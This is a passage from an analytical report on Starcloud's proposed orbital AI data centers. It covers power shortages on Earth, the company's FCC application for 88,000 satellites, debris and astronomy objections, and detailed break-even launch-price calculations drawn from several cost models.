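The votes are good evidence for Johnston's view that sites on Earth will get harder to find, but weaker evidence that building will stop. The United States has more than 20,000 counties, cities and towns, and a developer who loses a vote in one can try another, though perhaps one with worse power lines. Local voters can't block a satellite, and it doesn't raise anyone's electricity bill. This part of Starcloud's advantage is real, and after November it is probably worth more than when Benchmark invested.

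### Companies that bring their own power

The most serious objection to the premise is that a data center doesn't have to wait for the grid. In 2024, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got its first large computing cluster in Memphis running in 122 days. It moved into an empty factory and brought in gas turbines on trailers because the local utility couldn't yet supply enough power. According to Forethought, xAI installed hundreds of megawatts of gas generation in the city, and OpenAI and Oracle have placed large turbine orders for new sites in Texas. Forethought concludes that the power constraint isn't "fundamentally binding", because turbine makers can expand and companies can combine gas, solar panels and batteries, at some extra cost.

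In their model, one gigawatt of computing costs $37.6 billion over five years with a grid connection and $36.8 billion with solar panels and gas generators on site. With solar panels and enough batteries to do without gas, it costs $42.5 billion, 13% more than with the grid. The computers make up $25.6 billion of each total. A company that had already bought them and had to store them for a year would lose a fifth of their five-year life, worth about $5.1 billion. That is slightly more than the $4.9 billion premium for solar panels and batteries, so paying the premium would be cheaper than storing the computers for a year.

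If a year's delay costs $5 billion per gigawatt, customers should also be willing to pay Starcloud extra for computing in orbit, provided that orbit is the quickest place to get it.

Forethought acknowledges that turbine makers have backlogs of several years, so a company that orders now could wait about as long for private power as for a grid connection. xAI was quick partly because it was early and could rent existing turbines. Solar panels are easier to buy but take up a lot of land. American solar farms average 24% of their maximum output, so supplying 100 megawatts around the clock takes batteries and more than 400 megawatts of panels, which would cover roughly 2,000 to 3,000 acres.

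Gas turbines also reintroduce the problems of local opposition and permits. xAI started its Memphis turbines without air permits, arguing that temporary machines didn't need them. Residents and civil rights groups protested about the pollution, and in July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines, about a year after the first ones had started. Air pollution was one of the complaints behind the ballot measures of 2026, so the next company to try this may face stronger opposition.

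Johnston is right that these limits make building on Earth slower and more expensive, but the industry already adds gigawatts of capacity every year. Starcloud has launched one small test satellite. Even a badly delayed data center on the ground will be ready before a satellite that nobody has built yet, unless the delay runs well into the 2030s.

### What Starcloud asked the FCC for

Building in orbit lets Starcloud avoid local permits, but it still needs a federal license. The FCC licenses the radio transmitters on American satellites, and before granting a license it reviews how the operator will avoid collisions and dispose of dead satellites. In an application dated February 4, 2026, Starcloud (2026) asked to launch and operate the Starcloud Orbital Datacenter System, with up to 88,000 satellites.

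Starcloud made the same argument to the FCC that it makes to investors. According to Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026), the company wrote that data centers on the ground already face "severe roadblocks" and that space would be the most cost-effective and scalable place for computing "this decade". That is a faster schedule than Johnston gave GeekWire.

The satellites would fly in dawn-dusk orbits between 600 and 850 kilometers up. Starcloud's FCC technical form, *Satellite Space Station Authorizations*, lists an operational lifetime of five years for each one. To keep 88,000 in service, Starcloud would have to replace 17,600 a year, or about 48 a day.

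Almost all the data would travel by laser, which the FCC doesn't license. Starcloud described radio links as "strictly" a backup and asked the FCC to waive three requirements on that ground. The first is the processing round, in which the FCC considers rival requests for the same frequencies together. The other two are the deadlines for launching satellites and a bond of up to $5 million, which an operator forfeits if it misses those deadlines.

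The bond is about 1% of what Starcloud has raised, so the deadlines matter much more. They exist to stop companies from reserving frequencies and orbits they never use, and an operator that misses them normally loses the right to launch its remaining satellites. Launching half of the constellation would take 880 Starship flights.

### Where the application stands

The FCC accepted the application for review on March 13, which opened it to public comment. The agency had not approved the application by November 25, when it licensed Starmind, SpaceX's constellation of up to a million computing satellites. Marcia Smith wrote in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) that SpaceX's was the only such application approved so far. The FCC says it is still reviewing the others and will decide on them under its regular procedures.

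SpaceX's case is the best available guide to how long a decision takes and what it might contain. The FCC's notice, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), allowed 30 days for objections and 17 more for replies. The decision came eight months after that period ended. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute Modules* (2026) gives January 30 as the filing date, so SpaceX waited just under ten months in all. When SpaceX got its decision, Starcloud had been waiting almost as long. Starcloud had lost about a month at the start because the FCC took 37 days to accept its application, compared with five for SpaceX's.

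The order is 14 pages long, according to *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026). It allows satellites at altitudes from 500 to 1,002 kilometers and defers a decision on part of the request. The deferred part probably includes the higher orbits, since SpaceX had asked for up to 2,000 kilometers. All of Starcloud's altitudes fall within the approved range. The radio bands are also the same ones Starcloud wants, and SpaceX may use them only as a backup, without protection from interference.

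The FCC's deadlines are lenient. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 10% of the constellation by 2035, half by 2038 and all of it by 2040. It must also report twice a year on how many satellites it has launched and retired, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). If Starcloud got the same terms in early 2027, it would need one satellite by early 2034 and 8,800 by early 2036. The first satellite should be easy, but launching 8,800 would take 176 Starship flights.

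The FCC will probably approve Starcloud's application too. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, spoke warmly of Starmind's "competitor constellations" when he announced the decision. The agency has also been making its rules friendlier to applicants. On July 22 it voted 3-0 for a new licensing framework, over objections from the House science committee, according to Akin's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) reported that under the reform, the FCC will presume that a license is acceptable if it meets set criteria, and will reserve closer review for exceptional cases. Operators must now also share data about where their satellites are.

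Starcloud could still be one of the exceptional cases. SpaceX already operates more than 11,000 satellites, while Starcloud has operated one. In September the FCC asked another applicant for more detail, according to the headline of SatNews' *The FCC Asked Cowboy Space How Big Its Satellites Are* (2026). Critics say that Starcloud has not specified the size of its satellites either. A round of such questions would delay Starcloud by months, not years.

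### Debris and crowding

The *SWF Filing* (2026) from the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works to keep space usable, makes the most careful objection to Starcloud's plan. About 15,000 active satellites are in low Earth orbit, and Starcloud would add almost six times as many. The filing's main point is that the FCC's safety limits apply to one satellite at a time, so a risk that is acceptable for one can become serious when tens of thousands each carry it.

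The foundation didn't work out the totals for Starcloud, but the multiplication is simple. If every satellite only just met the usual limits, each five-year generation of 88,000 would produce these results:

| Limit for one satellite | Expected result for 88,000 |
|---|---|
| 99% chance of successful disposal | 880 dead satellites left in orbit |
| 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision | 88 collisions |
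| 1-in-10,000 chance that falling debris injures or kills someone | About 9 casualties |

These are upper limits, and a competent operator should do much better, because satellites with working engines can steer around most dangers. In its debris report, Starcloud said it would keep its satellites controllable throughout their lives and easy for other operators to track. It also promised that no piece reaching the ground would carry more than 15 joules, about the energy of a 1.5-kilogram brick dropped from one meter. If that is true, there should be close to zero casualties.

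The dead satellites are harder to dismiss. At a 1% failure rate, 176 would die each year. If all were in the highest orbit, where each would take 16.2 years to fall, about 2,850 would drift there at any time. Nobody can steer a dead satellite, so every working one that crosses its path would have to move. Starcloud could reduce the number by choosing lower orbits or building more reliable engines, but it has launched only one test satellite, so it has little evidence of how reliable its engines will be.

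Companies planning orbital data centers also all want the same dawn-dusk orbits. Starcloud told the FCC that its system would be "not economically viable at scale" in any other orbit. The Secure World Foundation noted that there is no accepted measure of how full an orbit is. It also noted that the rules for sharing space deal mainly with radio interference, and satellites linked by laser cause little of it. In theory, these orbits could get crowded without any company breaking a rule.

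The foundation asked the FCC to refuse or postpone the exceptions Starcloud wants and to approve the constellation in stages, allowing more satellites once the first ones have proved safe. The FCC did something similar in 2022, when it approved 7,500 of the roughly 30,000 satellites in SpaceX's second Starlink constellation and put off the rest. Staged approval would hardly slow Starcloud in its first years, when it will have few satellites to launch, but it would leave investors less sure that the company will ever reach 17.6 gigawatts. The FCC seems unlikely to be stricter about 88,000 satellites, though, since it has just licensed a million without requiring stages.

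In its reply to objectors, SpaceX (2026) said the FCC had repeatedly rejected arguments based on "exaggerated space sustainability risks". It was more polite to NASA, and offered to work with the agency to protect crewed spacecraft, science missions and safe launch windows.

### Astronomy and the upper atmosphere

The American Astronomical Society (2026) asked the FCC to reject Starcloud's application, or at least to wait for an independent study. Most satellites in low orbits pass into the Earth's shadow soon after dusk and become invisible. Starcloud's would stay in sunlight more than 99% of the time, so they would be visible from many observatories all night. The society argued that the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, which photographs wide areas of the sky, could not avoid so many satellites by pointing elsewhere. It also expects the radiators to interfere with infrared telescopes and the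 electronics with radio telescopes.

Starcloud can't fix much of this by changing orbits, because the orbit that is bad for astronomers is also what makes its power cheap. The company has said it will make its satellites dimmer but, according to the society, gave no technical details and accepted no binding limits.

The society's other concern is aluminum oxide. Satellites are largely aluminum, and they leave fine particles of the oxide when they burn up in the atmosphere. At three tons per satellite, 17,600 re-entries a year would burn up about 53,000 tons of hardware. The particles can seed clouds at high altitudes, and the astronomers say they might alter the Earth's heat balance. The Secure World Foundation said more cautiously that the effects of re-entry on this scale are "not yet fully understood".

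Neither objection is likely to stop the FCC. Smith reported that the agency said in the SpaceX order that effects on the environment and astronomy are outside its jurisdiction. The astronomers answered that no other licensing agency can take their concerns into account.

A court might still disagree with the FCC. The environmental law group Earthjustice has formally petitioned the agency to review the environmental effects of orbital data center projects, including similar ones proposed later, and the law requires the agency to respond. Earthjustice bases its right to request the review on a 2008 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington about birds and radio towers. More recently, the same court has favored satellite companies. In 2024 it upheld SpaceX's license for its second Starlink constellation against an environmental challenge from the International Dark-Sky Association.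 A lawsuit could take a year or two, but companies can usually keep launching in the meantime unless a judge orders them to stop.

### One license against many permits

Starcloud's route appears to involve less paperwork than building on Earth. Matching its constellation on the ground would take 176 data centers of 100 megawatts each, and every one would need a site, local approval and either a grid connection or its own power plant. Starcloud needs approval from one agency, the FCC, which decided a much larger application in ten months. FCC licenses for constellations have also long covered identical replacement satellites, so the company shouldn't have to apply again every five years.

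A single license also concentrates the risk. A refusal by the FCC, or a court order against it, would hold up all 88,000 satellites at once, whereas a developer who loses a vote in one town loses only one site. Other agencies may also become involved. The Secure World Foundation pointed out that the president has ordered the Department of Commerce to design an approval process for space activities that existing rules don't clearly cover, which could include orbital data centers. The rockets need separate licenses from the Federal Aviation Administration, and frequent launches would close airspace that airlines use. SpaceX would deal with most of that, but any delays would affect Starcloud too.

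Permission is also a smaller part of the job in orbit than on the ground. Once a utility connects a data center, electricity flows. Once the FCC licenses a constellation, the operator still has to build the satellites and find rockets to launch them. For a customer who wants 100 megawatts, the choices at the end of 2026 look roughly like this:

| Route | Time | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
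| Grid connection in a main market | More than four years on average, up to seven in some US regions | Studies, then new lines and transformers |
| On-site gas power | 122 days for xAI in Memphis, several years for a new turbine order | Turbines, a gas supply and air permits |
| Starcloud-3 satellites | First launch between 2028 and 2030, by Johnston's estimates | An FCC license, ten Starship flights and 500 satellites of a type that has never flown |

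SpaceX, the company with the most at stake in orbital computing, is still building on the ground. Musk said that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, could add about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity on Earth in 2027, EconoTimes reported on November 1. Musk's projects often take longer than he forecasts, but even a tenth of that capacity would be a gigawatt in one year, which Starcloud would need 100 Starship flights to match.

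So a customer in a hurry today has little reason to wait for Starcloud. The company could be faster later, if its factory works and Starship flies often. It would then build satellites ahead of demand and launch a customer's chips on the next available flight, perhaps within months of the order. That would be much faster than a four-year queue, provided the queue is still that long in the 2030s and SpaceX sells Starcloud the flights.

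## Whether power is cheaper in orbit, and at what launch price

Johnston expects computing to be cheaper in orbit than on Earth, even for customers who are in no hurry, once the launch price falls to about $500 per kilogram. Most independent estimates of this break-even price are lower, and one is as low as $50 per kilogram.

### Three savings on solar power

Johnston compares solar power in orbit with solar power on the ground, which he considers the cheapest source of energy on Earth. He told Sequoia Capital that ground solar has three big costs: land with a permit, batteries and other backup power, and panels. A satellite avoids nearly all of the land and backup power costs. Johnston says it also needs only one-eighth as many panels, because each produces eight times as much energy in orbit.

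Batteries are the largest cost in Forethought's model of a solar plant with no grid connection. To supply one kilowatt at all hours, the plant needs about 4.6 kilowatts of panels for $5,100, 80 kilowatt-hours of batteries for $14,000, and $1,200 of other equipment. It needs that much storage to get through several cloudy days in a row. If the plant can burn gas in bad weather, 12 hours of storage is enough, and the total falls from $20,300 to $5,600. A gas turbine that costs about $560 therefore removes most of what a satellite would save on batteries.

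The eightfold energy figure depends on where the ground panel is. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's Project Suncatcher, also gives "up to 8×" compared with a panel at mid-latitude. With the white paper's figures for sunlight in orbit, a ratio of eight means the ground panel averages about 17% of its peak output (95% × 1.4 ÷ 8), well below the median American solar farm's 24%.

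Forethought estimates a ratio of three to five. It assumes a well-chosen site where panels average 28% to 32% of their rated output, which gives a ratio between four and five. It also assumes that cheap silicon panels in orbit lose 8% of their output each year. That reduces the energy they produce over five years by about 15% and the ratio to about 3.5 to 4. Eight is reasonable for a cloudy place, but nobody would choose to build a solar-powered data center there. The exact ratio has a limited effect on the cost comparison because panels make up only a quarter of the cost of the plant with large batteries.

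Johnston adds that permitted land is getting so expensive that the break-even launch price is moving closer to $1,000 per kilogram. That seems unlikely. An extra $500 per kilogram would add $7,500 per kilowatt to Starcloud-3's launch cost. A solar-powered data center needs roughly 20 to 30 acres per megawatt, so land alone would have to cost $250,000 to $375,000 more per acre to make up the difference. Plots beside a good substation may sell for that much, but solar farms mostly use farmland and desert.

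### The white paper's $8.2 million

Feilden and colleagues broke down their 2024 comparison, for a 40-megawatt cluster over ten years, as follows:

| Cost | On Earth | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | $140 million, at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour | $2 million, for the solar array |
| Launch | None | $5 million, for one flight |
| Cooling | $7 million | Nothing extra |
| Backup power | $20 million | None |
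| Radiation shielding | None | $1.2 million |
| Total | $167 million | $8.2 million |

The founders calculated an energy cost of 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour from the launch and the solar array, about 22 times less than the average American wholesale price of 4.5 cents. They left out the chips, and also the body of the satellite because they assumed it would cost about as much as a data center building on Earth.

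Critics have focused on the plan to launch the data center in a single flight. The blogger angadh calculated in *Feasibility Analysis of Starcloud's $8.2 Million Space Data Centre* that the design would need up to 22 launches, including four for the solar arrays and four for the radiators. He based his array estimate on the International Space Station's arrays, which are old and heavy, so modern ones might need fewer flights. But one flight is certainly too few. At the white paper's figure of one kilogram per kilowatt, the shielding alone would weigh 40 tons, and the rocket carries 100. The founders also planned to include about 300 racks of Nvidia computers. On Earth, a rack of the type they chose weighs about 1.4 tons, so 300 would weigh about 400 tons before Starcloud removed any parts.

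Even with 22 flights at $5 million each, or $110 million, the total for orbit would be $113 million, still well below $167 million. The price of each flight matters much more than the number of flights. At $5 million for 100 tons, launch costs $50 per kilogram (the white paper's figure of $30 seems to be an arithmetic mistake). At Johnston's break-even price of $500 per kilogram, the same 22 flights would cost $1.1 billion.

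The $2 million for the solar array is also far too low. The founders started from the price of bare solar cells, as little as 3 cents per watt, but a finished array also needs wiring, a structure and a way to unfold. Forethought estimates $750 to $1,200 per kilowatt of steady power, or $30 million to $48 million for the cluster. Starcloud now expects its satellites to last five or six years, so a ten-year comparison should probably include two sets of satellites and launches.

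Forethought found Starcloud's published estimates "overly optimistic", though it said the company might have some clever engineering in mind. An investor in March 2026 didn't have to rely on those estimates, because by then Johnston was describing a specific satellite and giving its weight.

### What launch adds to a kilowatt-hour

With the weight and lifetime of a satellite, anyone can work out how much launch adds to the cost of its electricity:

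launch cost per kilowatt-hour = launch price × specific mass ÷ hours of life

Starcloud-3 should weigh 15 kilograms per kilowatt. Over a five-year life, or 43,800 hours, launch at $500 per kilogram therefore costs 500 × 15 ÷ 43,800, or about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour produced. The table also shows the result for a satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the figure in a worked example from *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

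| Launch price per kilogram | Launch cost per kilowatt-hour at 15 kg/kW | At 40 kg/kW |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 51 cents | $1.37 |
| $500 | 17 cents | 46 cents |
| $250 | 8.6 cents | 23 cents |
| $100 | 3.4 cents | 9.1 cents |
| $50 | 1.7 cents | 4.6 cents |

These figures are on the low side because they assume that the satellite runs at full power for all five years and that borrowing is free. At 10% interest, the 17 cents becomes nearly 23. Turyshev also calculated that if about a tenth of the satellites fail each year, each kilowatt-hour delivered costs 27% more.

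Johnston's own figure is much lower than 17 cents. According to The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation*, he expects Starcloud-3 to offer power at around 5 cents per kilowatt-hour if the launch price falls to about $500 per kilogram. At that price, launch alone would cost 5 cents per kilowatt-hour only if the satellite weighed 4.4 kilograms per kilowatt or lasted 17 years. The satellite Starcloud is designing would need a launch price of about $146 per kilogram to reach 5 cents, excluding the cost of building it.

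At $88 per kilogram, launch alone would cost the full 3 cents in Starcloud's letter of intent. The cheaper of Forethought's two solar arrays would add 1.7 cents, so launch would have to cost about $37 per kilogram to keep the total at 3 cents.

Johnston also told Sequoia that energy will eventually cost "much lower than half a cent" per kilowatt-hour, including launch. At 15 kilograms per kilowatt, half a cent covers launch only at prices below $15 per kilogram. Forethought estimates that fuel and ground operations for a Starship flight will never cost much less than $13 per kilogram. The claim makes more sense for the white paper's long-term plan. At 2.5 kilograms per kilowatt and a ten-year life, half a cent would cover a launch price of $175 per kilogram.

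At a launch price of $500 per kilogram, savings on electricity alone would not cover the cost of launch. Johnston uses 8 cents per kilowatt-hour as the price of power on Earth, or about $3,500 per kilowatt over five years. Launching a kilowatt of Starcloud-3 would cost $7,500. If a satellite saved its owner only the electricity bill, the break-even launch price would be $234 per kilogram, assuming the satellite cost nothing to build.

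### What else a satellite replaces

Johnston told Sequoia that most people talk only about the price of energy and miss a large part of the saving. A data center on the ground also needs chillers, cooling towers, backup batteries and equipment to convert the grid's alternating current. He estimates that new infrastructure on Earth, excluding chips, costs $15 million to $20 million per megawatt. He says Starcloud's costs less than $5 million because it is "just literally solar panels, radiators".

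His figure for Earth is reasonable. Turyshev uses a range of $10 million to $40 million per megawatt for the same kind of infrastructure. In a cost table by van Berkel, the electrical equipment, cooling, land, construction and water supply cost $27 million to $41 million in total. Van Berkel also estimates that energy for one gigawatt costs $600 million a year, or about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is close to Johnston's 8 cents.

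The $5 million for orbit is more doubtful. It can't include launch at $500 per kilogram, because launch alone would cost $7.5 million per megawatt. If the figure covers only the satellite, Starcloud has to build it for $333 per kilogram, far less than spacecraft normally cost. Johnston told SpaceNews that Starcloud has to build in-house "because the cost equation is brutal". In Forethought's middle scenario, everything except the computers costs $9.4 million per megawatt, including launch at $100 per kilogram. That total falls below $5 million only in Forethought's most optimistic scenario.

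By Johnston's figures, a kilowatt on Earth costs $15,000 to $20,000 for infrastructure and $3,500 for electricity over five years. In orbit it costs $5,000 plus the launch. The two costs would be equal at a launch price of $900 to $1,230 per kilogram, well above the break-even price he claims.

But that comparison charges the whole cost of a building to its first five years. After five years the satellite burns up, while the building, the grid connection and most of the cooling system are still there for the next set of chips. The break-even price depends heavily on how long the infrastructure on the ground lasts:

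| Life of infrastructure on the ground | Break-even launch price per kilogram |
|---|---|
| 5 years | $900 to $1,230 |
| 10 years | $400 to $570 |
| 20 years | $150 to $230 |
| 20 years, with 8% interest on both sides | $260 to $400 |

Forethought assumes that a ground data center's infrastructure lasts 20 years. Interest on that infrastructure improves the comparison for orbit, because the owner has to finance all 20 years at the start. Johnston's $500 figure fits a life of about ten years. There is a case for a life that short, since each generation of AI chips packs more power into a rack, and an older building may need new cooling and wiring long before the building itself wears out. But land and grid connections don't wear out, and Johnston says both are becoming scarce.

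A break-even launch price between $150 and $400 seems reasonable based on Johnston's figures, if Starcloud-3 weighs 15 kilograms per kilowatt and costs $5,000 per kilowatt to build.

The same figures help explain the 3-cent price in the letter of intent. At $5,000 per kilowatt, the satellite adds 11.4 cents to every kilowatt-hour before launch costs. With launch at $100 per kilogram, Starcloud would have to collect nearly 15 cents per kilowatt-hour in total. The 3 cents can therefore only be the electricity part of the bill, with about 12 cents more in hosting fees. Data centers on the ground often charge for space and power separately too, so a customer would have to compare total bills rather than 3 cents with 8.

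### Forethought's six scenarios

Forethought's model, published in May 2026, is the most complete of the independent ones. It sets three scenarios in orbit beside the three on Earth, all for one gigawatt over five years:

| Scenario | Total | Total without the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, grid connection | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Earth, solar panels and gas | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
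| Earth, solar panels and batteries | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

Orbit costs more than every option on the ground at a launch price of $250 and less than all of them at $100. A straight line between those two scenarios would put the break-even price at about $130 against a grid connection and $185 against solar panels with batteries. These estimates are rough because Forethought changed more than the launch price between scenarios. It assumed servers 17% lighter than on Earth in the $100 scenario and 54% lighter in the $50 one, with warmer, lighter radiators in both. The totals for orbit also include about 38% extra spending on launch and other hardware to make up for failed chips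 that nobody can replace.

Forethought's other well-known figure, $250 per kilogram, is the launch price at which a solar array in orbit would cost as much, including launch, as a solar plant with gas backup on the ground. It covers only the power supplies. For each kilowatt of steady power, an array like those on Starlink satellites costs about $1,200 and weighs 17.56 kilograms, while the ground plant costs $5,590. The difference of about $4,390 would pay for launching the array at $250 per kilogram.

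Forethought also modeled a lighter array and a plant that relies on batteries alone. The same subtraction gives a break-even price for each combination:

| Solar array in orbit | Against solar panels and gas | Against solar panels and batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Like Starlink's, 17.56 kg/kW | $250 | $1,090 |
| Lighter design, 8.43 kg/kW | $570 | $2,320 |

Forethought's own data give Johnston's range of $500 to $1,000 if we compare only the power supplies and assume either light panels or a competitor that can't get gas turbines. Cheaper batteries on Earth would lower the figures in the table's right-hand column. If batteries cost $50 per kilowatt-hour instead of $175, the $1,090 would fall to about $520.

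The lowest figure, $50, is the launch price at which Forethought expects solar power in orbit to be cheaper than any source on Earth, at 2.5 to 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The comparison favors the sources on Earth because it leaves out the cost of batteries and backup power, which a data center supplied by a wind farm would need on a calm night.

### Turyshev's condition

Turyshev starts from the weight of the satellite. His main result is a condition that any orbital data center has to meet if it competes for customers on Earth, with every term in dollars per kilowatt delivered to the computers:

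(launch price + building cost per kilogram) × specific mass + communications + operations ≤ cost of infrastructure on Earth

He estimates a specific mass of 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. In his example, which uses 40, building and launching the satellite can together cost at most $250 per kilogram to match infrastructure on Earth that costs $10,000 per kilowatt. The limit rises to $500 if the infrastructure on Earth costs $20,000 per kilowatt, and to $1,000 if it costs $40,000. A Falcon 9 launch alone costs 3.4 to 13.5 times these limits.

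The $250 to $1,000 per kilogram has to cover the satellite as well as the launch, though people sometimes quote it as a launch price. Turyshev's condition is still easier for Starcloud to meet than it looks. With Starcloud's 15 kilograms per kilowatt and Johnston's $15,000 to $20,000 per kilowatt for infrastructure on Earth, the allowance rises to between $1,000 and $1,330 per kilogram. Subtracting $333 to build the satellite leaves roughly $670 to $1,000 for launch. Nearly all the disagreement between Turyshev and Johnston is therefore about how much the satellite weighs per kilowatt.

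The condition favors orbit by counting the full construction cost on Earth, although buildings outlast satellites. Turyshev deals with lifetimes in a separate calculation, where he also points out that chips in orbit fall behind newer ones on the ground. The condition also leaves out the electricity bill that a satellite avoids, which favors Earth.

Turyshev also counts the cost of moving data, which Johnston's break-even price doesn't seem to include. In one of Turyshev's examples, a workload exchanges 15 gigabytes with the ground for each kilowatt-hour. At about one cent per gigabyte, a relay network would add 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly as much as launch at $500. A text chatbot needs far less data, so this cost should be small for much of the work Starcloud wants, though it could be large for video.

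### Google's $200

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues counted only the cost of launch. They started with a 575-kilogram Starlink satellite, estimated from the size of its panels that it produces about 28 kilowatts, and spread the launch price over five years. At $200 per kilogram, launching each kilowatt of capacity costs about $810 a year. American data centers pay between $570 and $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of power, so the two costs are "roughly comparable".

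The result depends on the choice of satellite. OneWeb, another broadband constellation, has satellites that weigh 150 kilograms and produce only 0.8 kilowatts, so launching them would cost $7,500 per kilowatt per year. Starlink is the better guide, but its satellites don't carry racks of AI chips or the radiators to cool them.

Google says its $200/kg estimate isn't a full economic analysis, and it leaves out the cost of building the satellite. *The $200/kg Threshold* points out that people sometimes repeat the figure as if it proved that a data center in space would beat one on Earth, which Google never claimed.

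In the first version of their paper, from November 2025, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues noted that studies of solar power from space treat $500 per kilogram to a much higher orbit as the threshold for a viable project. SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket can carry only about 40% as much to that orbit as to low orbit, so the equivalent price for low orbit is $200. Johnston's $500 is for low orbit, so the older studies don't support it.

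### Why the estimates differ

Converting the launch prices to dollars per kilowatt removes most of the disagreement. Forethought doesn't state a mass per kilowatt for its whole data centers, but in its slower forecast 1,095 Starship flights carry about 4 gigawatts. At 150 tons per flight, that is about 41 kilograms per kilowatt.

| Estimate | Specific mass | Break-even launch price | Launch cost per kilowatt | Compared with |
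|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston | 15 kg/kW | $500 | $7,500 | Solar power on Earth |
| Forethought, power supply only | 17.6 kg/kW | $250 | $4,400 | Solar plant with gas |
| Forethought, whole data center | About 40 kg/kW | About $100 | About $4,000 | Whole data center |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | 20.5 kg/kW | $200 | $4,100 | Electricity bill |

The break-even launch prices differ by a factor of five per kilogram but by less than a factor of two per kilowatt, and the three independent results are all close to $4,000 per kilowatt. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because each result compares launch with something different and the Google paper's ground costs cover a wide range. Still, $4,000 is a useful rule of thumb for what a customer can afford to pay to launch a kilowatt. That works out to about $270 per kilogram for a satellite that weighs 15 kilograms per kilowatt, and $100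 per kilogram for one that weighs 40.

Elon Musk's estimates look better mainly because he assumes lighter satellites. He has spoken of 100 kilowatts per ton, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Van Berkel calculated that at $200 per kilogram, launching a gigawatt of such satellites would cost $2 billion, compared with the $35 billion to $60 billion he gives for building a gigawatt data center on Earth. If the satellites weighed four times as much, launching them would cost $8 billion.

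### Whether Starcloud-3 can be light enough

In McKinsey's interview *The case for data centers in space*, Johnston described Starcloud-3 as "approximately" 200 kilowatts and "about three tons". Starcloud has not published a breakdown of that weight.

Existing satellites are only a rough guide, because outsiders don't agree on how much power they produce. Van Berkel puts Starlink V3, SpaceX's larger broadband satellite, at 100 kilowatts and 2,000 kilograms, or 20 kilograms per kilowatt. Forethought estimates that panels of almost the same size produce only 50 kilowatts, which would double the ratio to 40. Van Berkel assumed very efficient cells, while Forethought assumed ordinary ones and subtracted losses from wiring and from the gaps between cells.

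Starcloud can leave out some of the parts that make a Starlink satellite heavy. Johnston told Sequoia that antennas account for much of Starlink's mass and cost, and Starcloud-3 will use two lasers instead. Starcloud-3 also needs only one reaction wheel, a heavy spinning disk that turns a satellite, while most satellites carry at least three. The satellite will be very long, so Earth's gravity will pull slightly harder on the near end than on the far end and keep it pointing the right way.

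The panels and radiators are harder to shrink. In Turyshev's main example, the panels weigh 16.9 kilograms per kilowatt and the radiators 12.5. Everything else, including the structure, engines, shielding and computers, adds between 5 and 30. The lightest panels and radiators in Forethought's model weigh about 9 and 6. With those and the minimum of 5 for everything else, the satellite would still weigh about 20 kilograms per kilowatt. To reach 15, Starcloud would have to beat the optimistic end of both studies.

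It is also unclear where Starcloud measures the 200 kilowatts. If that is the output of the panels, some of it must run the pumps, lasers and power converters, and only the rest reaches the chips. Turyshev allows 25% on top of what the computers use. On that basis, only 160 kilowatts would reach the chips, and the specific mass would be nearly 19. Launch at $500 would then cost 21 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 17.

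A target of 15 is therefore ambitious, though probably not impossible for a satellite with no antennas and very light panels. If Starcloud ends up at 20, the launch price can be at most $200 under the $4,000 rule, less than half of what Johnston says he needs.

Customers who can't get power on Earth could pay more for launch. Computers left idle for a year would lose $5,100 per kilowatt in value, so a customer who avoids that wait could add this amount to the $4,000. The total of $9,100 per kilowatt would cover a launch price of about $600 per kilogram for a satellite of 15 kilograms per kilowatt, but only about $230 per kilogram for one of 40 kilograms per kilowatt.

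## Whether launch will be cheap and available in time

Starcloud designed almost all of its planned satellites to fly on Starship, which so far has made only test flights and carried only SpaceX's own satellites. Before Starcloud can compete with data centers on Earth, SpaceX has to make Starship cheap to fly, sell flights to outside customers at close to cost, and have enough flights to spare.

### What a launch costs today

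Forethought puts today's launch price at about $1,500 per kilogram, while Turyshev gives about $3,400 for a dedicated Falcon 9. The lower figure is probably for Falcon Heavy, SpaceX's larger rocket, which has a list price of about $97 million and a maximum payload of about 64 tons, or $1,500 per kilogram. Nobody can buy a launch at that price, because SpaceX must discard all three boosters to lift 64 tons and charges more than the list price to do so. Most customers have used Falcon 9, so $3,400 is closer to what an operator with a full load would have paid.

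Small satellites cost more per kilogram to launch because they share a rocket with dozens of others, an arrangement called rideshare. SpaceX advertised rideshare at $6,500 per kilogram in 2025. At that price, launching a 450-kilogram Starcloud-2 costs about $2.9 million, or $366,000 per kilowatt. A customer who could use a data center on Earth instead can afford roughly $4,000 per kilowatt, so Starcloud-2 makes sense only for edge workloads.

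### What reuse does to the cost

Starship has two stages. The lower one, a booster called Super Heavy, powers the first part of the climb and then flies back to the launch tower, where two mechanical arms catch it. The upper stage, called Ship, continues to orbit, releases its payload and returns to the same arms. Forethought assumes that a booster costs $60 million to build and a Ship $30 million. It divides each amount by the number of flights that stage makes, then adds as much as $5 million per flight for fuel, ground crews and repairs.

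| Scenario | Flights per booster | Flights per Ship | Cost per flight | Payload | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 1 | 1 | $95 million | 200 tons | $475 |
| Booster reuse only | 10 | 1 | $41 million | 180 tons | $228 |
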